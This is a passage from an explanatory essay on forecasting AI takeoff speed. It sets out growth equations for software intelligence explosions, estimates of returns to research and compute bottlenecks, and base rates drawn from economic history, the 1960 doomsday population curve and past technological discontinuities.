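| Equally weighted average of both | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Before the shift, the Bates–Granger formula gives the past average a weight of 1 and the no-change forecast a weight of 0, so the forecaster would discard the method that does best afterward. Wang and colleagues report that Hendry and Clements found the same kind of reversal. After a shift, a model that had seemed to add nothing to another could become the better one, while the previously dominant model failed badly.

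The equally weighted average is never the best of the three here, but it avoids the worst errors. Wang and colleagues recommend simple averages or weights that change over time when such shifts are likely. Changing weights would eventually favor the no-change forecast, but only after the shift had produced enough errors to reveal it. That might be too late to help during a takeoff that lasts months.

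## Building a causal model of takeoff from historical inputs

A causal model can predict an acceleration before one appears in the historical data. Most causal models of takeoff use an equation that economists developed to explain why steady technological progress requires more and more researchers. The equation's parameters come from the history of research fields, so these models already combine causal reasoning with base rates.

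### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the original version in 1995. Let A stand for software quality, usually measured by how little computing power (compute) a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Let E stand for research effort, such as the number of researchers. Then:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

λ measures the returns to more effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work and can't do every step in parallel. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software quality cuts the growth rate by 29 percent unless effort increases.

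While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, better software also supplies more researchers, since a program that needs half the compute can run twice as many copies on the same chips. If E rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A now takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. When growth keeps speeding up this way with a fixed stock of chips, researchers call it a software intelligence explosion.

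Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, so all the doublings together, however many there are, fit into about 15 times the length of the first. The equation therefore reaches infinite quality on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last, and the total has no limit. This table gives the total time in multiples of the first doubling:

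| Doublings | Total improvement | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | Steady pace | λ = 0.6, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| 53 | 10^16-fold | 14.6 | 53 | 535 |

Over the first ten doublings, the acceleration factor rises to 2 in one case and falls to 0.5 in the other. The total times still differ by less than a factor of two. Whether λ exceeds β matters far more if software can improve a millionfold or more.

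The condition also leaves out the jump in research effort when AI takes over from people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If effort rose a thousandfold and λ were 0.6, progress would become 63 times as fast. With β at 0.7, progress would then slow, but it would return to its old pace only after software quality had doubled about 60 times. Takeoff could therefore be fast without an explosion, unless a shortage of something other than labor slows research.

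### Returns to research

The condition that λ exceeds β is the same as saying that their ratio, r, exceeds 1. This ratio is called the returns to research. Forecasters can estimate it from two growth rates. If quality has grown steadily while effort increased, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which gives:

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of E

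If research effort in a field doubled five times while quality doubled six times, r is 1.2.

The ratio depends heavily on which fields the forecaster uses as a reference class. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found that steady progress had required ever more research in fields from agriculture to computer chips. With λ set to 1, they estimated β at 0.2 for Moore's law and 3.1 for the US economy as a whole, which gives r values of 5 and 0.3. A forecaster would therefore predict an explosion if they expected AI software to behave like chips, but not if they expected it to behave like the average of all technologies. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's measure of effort is spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, so the returns to labor alone would be lower.

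AI software is a closer match. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measured research effort by published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models was 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for the other two fields extended below 1, and the wider of these was 0.4 to 2.7.

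They also tried using OpenAI's staff and compute from late 2022 as the measure of effort. They put annual logarithmic growth at 0.85 for staff, 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for software efficiency. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, effort grew by 1.15 a year, so r is about 0.96. Counting only staff raises r to 1.3.

| Past record | Measure of effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Research spending | 5 |
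| Three fields of AI software | Published papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| OpenAI since late 2022 | Staff and compute | 0.96 |
| US economy | Research spending | 0.3 |

All these estimates have errors, which push in different directions. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from computer vision, and counting OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out academic research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at the companies, so including it would raise r. But Chan and colleagues note that compute grew rapidly throughout the period. Some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind current language models, help much more at large scale, so part of the measured progress may have depended on that growth. This would make r too high for a future in which compute is fixed.

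The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates but not how quickly. Chan and colleagues averaged the three fields of AI software and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, which the usual version of the theory rules out. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speedup would take about 32 months.

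Forecasts of this kind take their numbers from historical data and use a causal model to predict what will happen once AI replaces human researchers. But the equation has only described periods when inputs grew by a few percent a year, and Ho and Whitfill warn that it may fail when inputs grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

### The dispute over compute

Researchers also need compute to run experiments, and it might not grow nearly as fast as AI labor. The effect depends on how well labor can substitute for compute. Economists often describe this with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights, it is:

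research effort = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is positive, labor and compute are good substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and with fixed compute even unlimited labor can raise effort by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ). That limit is 32 when ρ is −0.2, but only 4 when ρ is −0.5. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar figure for ρ = −0.2, with unlimited superintelligent AI making software progress about 30 times as fast.

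A limit of this kind prevents a software explosion in the strict sense, but a 30-fold speedup would still fit a year of progress into 12 days. The speedup would not last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while effort could no longer rise. If β is 0.5, the pace would return to its old level after about ten doublings, which together would take about as long as three did before the speedup.

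Data from AI companies have not settled the value of ρ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labor and compute were substitutes. In a second model, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, labor and compute were complements. The results differ because the two models make different assumptions about how much compute a useful experiment needs. If researchers have to test ideas on AI models near the size of the largest ones, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow.

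Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research could improve these methods. AI researchers might also shift toward ideas that need less compute to test. More efficient software alone does not remove the problem, because it also reduces the compute needed for full-scale training, and the next generation's experiments may grow to match.

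Ho and Whitfill worked out the intermediate Cobb–Douglas case, where ρ is 0. More labor always helps, but it helps less when compute stays fixed. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, the returns to labor alone are a third of r. Their central estimates for the three AI fields then fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, which is too low for an explosion. The assumption about compute therefore matters more than the choice among AI fields. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover.

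### Training time and physical limits

Even with enough compute, each round of improvement takes time, since training a leading model can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time to complete one round of the feedback loop the "generation time." The core equation implicitly assumes that improvements feed back immediately. Ord shows that a singularity is possible only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

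Growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) added a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research, and found that any delay prevents software quality from reaching infinity in finite time. But if r is 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' example, and the delay is three months, the total number of doublings eventually grows by about 39 percent every three months. The lack of a singularity would make little difference to someone preparing for takeoff.

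Developers may also be able to shorten the delay. Chan and colleagues mention improving a model repeatedly after its initial training, and training more efficiently to reach a given level of ability sooner. Nobody knows how much either approach could shorten the delay.

Some research also has to happen in sequence. The core equation predicts almost instant progress given enough researchers, which Ho and Whitfill consider implausible because experiments still take time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that the need for sequential work could slow progress even where historical growth rates pass the usual test for an explosion.

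Physical limits eventually end the process. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI fully automates AI research. That is 20 to 53 doublings, the range covered by the last two rows of the first table. Forethought equates this to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace, which includes growth in compute. There is no historical record of software approaching its limits that could narrow the range.

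These constraints make the equation's dates less meaningful. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, progress is ten times as fast after 17 months and infinitely fast after 19. Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as a sign that the model has broken down. A forecaster should therefore use the equation for the early part of takeoff and separate estimates for when the acceleration will stop.

### Conditions for an explosion in the 2026 papers

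Earlier models mostly asked what would happen after AI had automated all AI research. Papers from 2026 also study partial automation, which forecasters can already observe. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without any growth in human labor, compute or other outside inputs. Their main condition is:

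returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. Their product measures how strongly an improvement in software leads to further improvements.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. They set the returns to research at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They put the last term at about 6.5, so one extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent for acceleration to sustain itself. They used engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point since companies released coding agents. By this estimate, the feedback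 was too weak to sustain acceleration but was getting stronger.

This conclusion depends on which record of software progress the forecaster uses. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering every stage of development, that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the returns to research would roughly double and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so the condition would already hold. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing faster than the calculation assumes, the returns are lower.

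Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating many copies of a weak AI as equal to one capable researcher. By that logic, enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model replaces the single condition for an intelligence explosion with two. Efficiency must improve fast enough for a fixed stock of chips to supply much more AI labor, and AI must take over new kinds of research task fast enough that the remaining human tasks don't delay the rest. Fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other, so the slower one determines whether an explosion happens.

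In this version, AI never has to automate all research, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli estimated the returns at 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, which occurred in 49 percent of his simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The 49 percent is probably too high as an overall forecast because his model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

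Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, extend the condition to several research fields that help one another. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software raises the output of software research by 0.8 percent and hardware research by 0.3 percent. A 1 percent improvement in hardware raises them by 0.4 and 0.5 percent. Neither field can accelerate alone, because its effect on itself is below 1. Together they can, because the combined strength of the feedback is 1.03. (This is the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects.)

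Their full model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. They found that tasks AI can't yet do don't necessarily prevent a singularity if automation advances quickly enough. A shortage of compute is therefore less decisive over several years than over a few months, since hardware takes time to design and build.

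### Detailed and simple models

Forecasters disagree about how much of this detail to include. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has 33 parameters and divides progress into three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model estimates when this will happen by extrapolating METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, adjusting for slower growth in compute and for AI's help with its own development. In the second stage, AI improves at "research taste," the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

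METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, presents an eight-parameter model that combines the growth equation with a curve for the share of research tasks that AI can do. That share rises with software efficiency and compute but never reaches 100 percent. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so automating 90 percent of the work makes human labor ten times as productive. Kwa deliberately chose this cautious assumption. In Tadepalli's model, AI can partly compensate for the remaining tasks by doing more of the others, so automating 90 percent could raise research effort up to about 370-fold.

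| | AI Futures Project, December 2025 | METR, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Starting evidence | Length of coding tasks AI can complete | Software efficiency growing fivefold a year |
| Full automation | Coding first, then all AI research | Never quite reached |
| Research taste | Separate skill | Not separate from coding |
| Labor and compute | Slight complements | Cobb–Douglas |
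| Main result | 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within a year | AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032 (median) |

The AI Futures figures come from the project's December 2025 announcement, which it corrected slightly in January 2026. They use the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers. Under those parameters, there was also a 43 percent chance that the same interval would last less than three years. In his own forecast, Lifland raised the two probabilities to 30 and 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out automated hardware research and wider economic automation.

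In 38 percent of the simulations, improvements in research taste alone were enough to make each doubling of research speed faster than the last. With median parameters, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the last. By the time research taste had doubled, ideas had become about 2.4 times as hard to find. In the developers' earlier model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. They attribute most of the difference to a lower estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. They based that estimate on how quickly AI has historically moved through the human range of performance in other areas.

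The case for the simpler model is that people can understand it and that it relies on fewer guesses. Kwa points out that one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether longer tasks get easier for AI to master, can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Most of the uncertainty in his own model comes from how fast ideas get harder to find and how quickly better AI leads to more automation. He found that his simplifications mostly preserved the larger model's conclusions about timing.

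That agreement doesn't extend to takeoff speed. Kwa presents his model as a forecast of when AI will automate research. His assumptions rule out an explosion, so the model can't count as evidence that one is unlikely. When automation is nearly complete, the feedback from better software is equivalent to a λ of at most 0.23 in the core equation, below his lowest value of β, 0.3. The model still predicts 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, largely because he assumes that compute keeps growing.

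The AI Futures Model can represent both outcomes, which is the main argument for its extra detail. But its developers say that only some of its parameters have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo, one of them, trusts it less for takeoff speed than for dates, and thinks that disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than the values of the parameters. Kwa thinks that testing his model on data from before 2026 probably isn't feasible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

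Adding detail to a model of takeoff speed is most useful when it separates quantities that forecasters can measure. Research taste might be one, since an experiment could compare the studies that AI systems choose to run with those that people choose. Until someone measures it, the core equation with a range of values for λ, β and ρ captures much of the same uncertainty as a more detailed model, with far fewer guesses.

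## Economic growth as the reference class

Some forecasters skip the details of AI research and ask how often economic growth has sped up before. The answer depends on where they start counting. Jones reports in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. If each decade counts as one case, there are 15 cases without a lasting acceleration, and the rule of succession gives about a 6 percent chance of one in the next decade. But over the past ten thousand years, growth has sped up enormously.

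### One equation, opposite base rates

A single equation covers the competing readings of the past:

growth rate of output = constant × output^B

This equation has the same form as the one for AI software, with output in place of software quality. If growth is steady, B is 0. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version of it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and got a B of 0.55, which means a larger economy grows faster. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found the opposite pattern in productivity across countries. They argue that productivity rises by a similar amount each year, not by a similar percentage, which makes B −1. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent by the time it reaches 200.

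| Past record | B | Growth rate after the quantity doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity in many countries | −1 | Half as high |
| US income per person, about 150 years | 0 | The same |
| World output since 10,000 BCE | 0.55 | 46% higher |
| World population, years 1 to 1958 | 1 | Twice as high |

The last row comes from a 1960 forecast that failed. The rows differ partly because they measure different things. For most of history, growth in world output came almost entirely from population growth, while living standards barely changed. A forecaster who compares US income per person with world output changes both the quantity and the period.

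### Growth as a sequence of modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson divided two million years of world output into periods of steady growth. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, which is about 250 times as fast. Under industry, it is heading toward a doubling every 6.3 years, about 140 times as fast as under farming. If the next jump in the growth rate is of similar size, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

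That narrow range depends on the choice of model. Hanson also modeled growth as the sum of four separate terms, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. This version needs an extra mode between farming and industry to reproduce the gradual industrial revolution, so some of its jumps are small. Its estimates of the next doubling time range from 0.05 to 4 years.

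Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-term version predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold growth. The version he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry 40 years too late. He concluded that the models predict growth rates better than dates.

Growth since then has been slower than his preferred version implied. That version put the midpoint of the change from farming to industry in 2020, when growth should have been more than 5 percent a year, the average of the two modes' rates. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled from 2000 to 2019, which is growth of 3.7 percent a year.

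The base rate of new modes also depends on how the forecaster measures time. Two transitions in two million years imply a chance of about 0.01 percent per century. But Hanson estimates that output doubled about 9 times under hunting, 8 times under farming and at least 9 times so far under industry, which is about one transition for every 13 doublings. If output keeps doubling every 19 years, the chance of another transition in the next century is about one in three. Counting doublings makes more sense if new modes depend on the size of the economy, for example because a larger economy produces more attempts to find them. That is a causal claim, and two transitions are too few to confirm it.

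### A hyperbolic curve with noise

Roodman's model has no separate modes. With B at 0.55, each doubling of output takes 68 percent as long as the one before, so output reaches infinity on a definite date, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Roodman added random shocks at every moment to allow for events such as an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median date at which output reaches infinity is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

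That tiny probability assumes that the equation is right, and Roodman's own checks give reasons to doubt it. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted, and since 1960 growth has fallen increasingly short of the model's predictions. With this B, a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) puts average world growth since 1900 at about 3 percent a year. If growth in 2019 is set to 3 percent, the same equation reaches infinity around 2080.

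The ancient data are also poor. Hanson's series has 54 points, only two of them from before 10,000 BCE. Economists have to infer early output from population estimates by assuming that most people lived near subsistence. Raising or lowering the early estimates moved Roodman's median date only between 2043 and 2050. The choice of what to measure mattered much more. The median date was 2175 when he fitted the model to population, and the typical simulated economy exploded before 6600 BCE when he fitted it to output per person.

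Roodman takes the result as a sign that growth is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. He thinks growth could collapse as well as accelerate. In one simulation, he let economic activity use up natural resources. Output rose rapidly until the resources were gone, then fell to zero.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

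One forecast of hyperbolic growth has already reached its date. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years. The curve reached infinity in late 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, they named Friday, 13 November as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

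The formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until November 2026. It gives about 5 billion people in 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the formula gives 11 billion for 2010, when there were 7 billion, and about 28 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

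The curve failed because the feedback loop behind it had broken down. For most of history, more people meant more inventions and more food, so still more people survived. Then parents in richer and healthier countries began to have fewer children, a change called the demographic transition. Shendruk notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and that the birth rate has since roughly halved.

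Yet the forecast stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, so three decades of good predictions did not show that its cause was still at work. The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction before the population did. In 1980 the formula required growth of 2.1 percent a year, but actual growth had already slowed to less than 2 percent. Anyone who extrapolates a curve should therefore check its slope and the causes that are supposed to keep it rising.

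Von Foerster probably expected something like this. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that the doomsday date was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster's paper really proposed that societies would find a way to control their numbers.

### Whether AI could restore the feedback

The demographic transition can also explain why the long and short records differ. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that labor, capital and technology all used to increase when output rose, and together made growth accelerate. Once extra output stopped producing extra people, labor dropped out of this feedback loop and growth could settle at a steady rate. AI could take labor's place in the loop if it can do the work that people do, because companies can spend extra output on computers that run more AI workers. Davidson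 calls growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, enough to double output every two to three years.

Roodman adds that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Standard models produce steady growth only if the economist assumes that something outside the model, such as population, grows steadily. US population growth has fallen from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, but income per person has kept growing at about the same pace. Without a good explanation for this steadiness, we have less reason to expect it to continue.

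Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against the idea that advanced AI could raise growth to about ten times the rate now common in rich countries. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* summarizes their review. They think AI that can substitute for human workers could restore the increasing returns behind the earlier acceleration, but they leave open whether this would happen and how long it could last.

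Forecasters can use this argument to combine the two base rates. They can weight the long record by the probability that AI will replace most human labor, including research, and give the remaining weight to the last 150 years. But the long record would then support only the direction of change. A B of 0.55 estimated from the old loop does not carry over to the new one, because the old loop depended on how fast people raise children, while the new one would depend on how fast companies build chips and data centers.

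### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that tasks AI can't do will hold back growth for decades. In their model, output depends on many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, limit the total. Charles Jones gives the example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but doesn't make its user 100 million times more productive.

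Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and that machines provide unlimited amounts of a share β of them. If the other tasks stay as they are, output is multiplied by:

1 ÷ (1 − β)

If machines take over another 1 percent of all tasks each year, output rises by 1 percent in the first year, 2 percent in the fifty-first and 11 percent in the ninety-first. The gains are larger if workers move to the remaining tasks, because output is then multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − β)², where β is the share of tasks automated. With 90 percent of tasks automated, output is 100 times its original level, compared with 10 times if workers don't move. In both cases, steady automation produces accelerating growth, and most of the gain comes near the end.

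Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to US data. They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth in the private business sector would have been 87 percent lower. In their model, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. These results are preliminary and rest on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year.

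The weak-links argument therefore limits the early part of an acceleration more than its eventual size. The two scenarios also come from the same model, so most of the disagreement is about which past industry AI will resemble. A critic, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the model's fastest scenario. He thinks AI will be more general than earlier machines, and he disputes the assumption that production always needs the same set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti anticipate this objection and argue that new tasks could limit growth further, because each would be another possible weak link. They treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, as when farmers replaced oxen with tractors.

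### Looking for early signs in economic data

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs of an acceleration. Two of his six tests, summarized in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, are whether productivity growth is rising and whether the share of income going to owners of capital is approaching 100 percent. Nordhaus found that productivity growth was slowing, and concluded from the tests as a whole that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100. In 2026, Charles Jones still described US growth as stable at roughly 2 percent a year.

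Christiano defines takeoff speed by how quickly world output doubles, so growth figures can test his definition. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, far above the average of about 3 percent since 1900. Growth figures can also help distinguish Jones and Tonetti's scenarios over the next decade, because growth would have to rise well above its usual range to reach 13 percent by 2040.

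Ordinary growth is much weaker evidence against a sudden takeoff. In Hanson's example, a new growth mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041. That year it raises the growth rate by only 6 percent of its usual value, for instance from 3 percent to about 3.2 percent, and the year before by less than 0.4 percent of that value. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. A forecaster who thinks such a takeoff could start in 2030 should expect ordinary growth figures until then, so seeing them gives a likelihood ratio close to 1.

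Output figures also can't measure the acceleration factor, or Davidson's interval between 20 percent and full automation of cognitive tasks, because AI can improve quickly without a matching change in the economy. A base rate for those measures has to come from how fast past technologies improved.

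## Earlier technologies as the reference class

The history of technology contains many more cases than economic history, which has few changes in growth. Forecasters use past technologies to estimate how often progress jumps ahead of its trend, how long ambitious inventions take to arrive, and how quickly people adopt them.

### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once:

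jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that increase of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a bigger one large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new value fell well outside it.

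AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found jumps of at least ten years' progress in 20 of them. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the atomic bomb, produced jumps that were both large and robust. Twelve of the 38 trends (32 percent) contained at least one such jump.

As with Hanson's growth modes, the base rate depends on whether the forecaster calculates it per year or per unit of progress. The average trend had a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in any year, which suggests about a 0.3 percent chance during a three-year takeoff. Calculating by progress suggests a higher rate, because on average 14 percent of a trend's total progress came from such jumps, and a takeoff would fit a great deal of progress into a few years.

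Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The group therefore treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. It collected about ninety suggestions, many in response to questions posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). It also studied two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no jump of ten years in either, although the image-recognition trend had only two years of earlier data.

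The size of a jump also depends on what the forecaster measures and which curve the forecaster extends:

| Event | Jump | Another way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 years in the speed of a short message | Slower than a ship for messages above about 1,400 words |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | About 400 years in ship size, if earlier growth was exponential | 11 to 13 years, if earlier growth was hyperbolic |
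| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 years in energy per unit of weight | No clear jump in cost-effectiveness |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that single features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. A forecaster should therefore expect more jumps in scores on a single AI test than in the overall value of AI's work.

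### The dispute over continuity

Christiano expects AI to improve continuously. In his blog post *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse at it. Many companies compete to make useful systems, so one of them would already be using or selling the slightly worse version, and its effects would be visible.

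Yudkowsky's precedents are human evolution and nuclear chain reactions. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees and similar in basic design, but only humans built a technological civilization. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he took human evolution as evidence that further improvements in intelligence don't become steeply harder to find. A chain reaction shows how a small change can have a huge effect. If each nuclear fission triggers 0.99 more on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.01 it is about 21,000 times as strong after 1,000 rounds.

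Christiano and Yudkowsky each think the other's cases leave out something crucial. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, so chimpanzees were not an earlier attempt at the same goal. AI companies do aim for usefulness at every step, he argued, which should leave fewer large improvements to stumble on. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that smooth curves such as economic output can hide abrupt inventions, and that smooth measures are easy to pick out afterward.

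AI Impacts' data support Christiano's view of how often jumps happen. Even among trends the group picked because they might contain jumps, two-thirds had no large, robust jump. But competition does not reliably prevent jumps. Several teams were preparing to fly the Atlantic after the *Daily Mail* offered a large cash prize, yet the first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner.

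Grace explains this jump as steady progress crossing a threshold. The Wright brothers' first plane, in 1903, could already fly about as fast as the record liner of 1909. Planes kept getting faster, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean until 1919, when the record for crossing it rose by many years' worth of gains at once. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern in 1957. A missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic, so the first to do it had to be much faster than any plane. Grace thinks someone following rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

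The underlying technology can therefore progress as continuously as Christiano expects and still produce the kind of sudden result that Yudkowsky expects. In a nuclear chain reaction, for example, the material can improve gradually, but the reaction grows exponentially once each fission triggers more than one other on average.

Jumps also tend to come with faster progress afterward. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is confirmed, a jump in an AI trend is a reason to expect faster progress later as well as a higher starting point.

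### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics in 2026 is a recent case for applying the method to AI. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for one year was four. The results included the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

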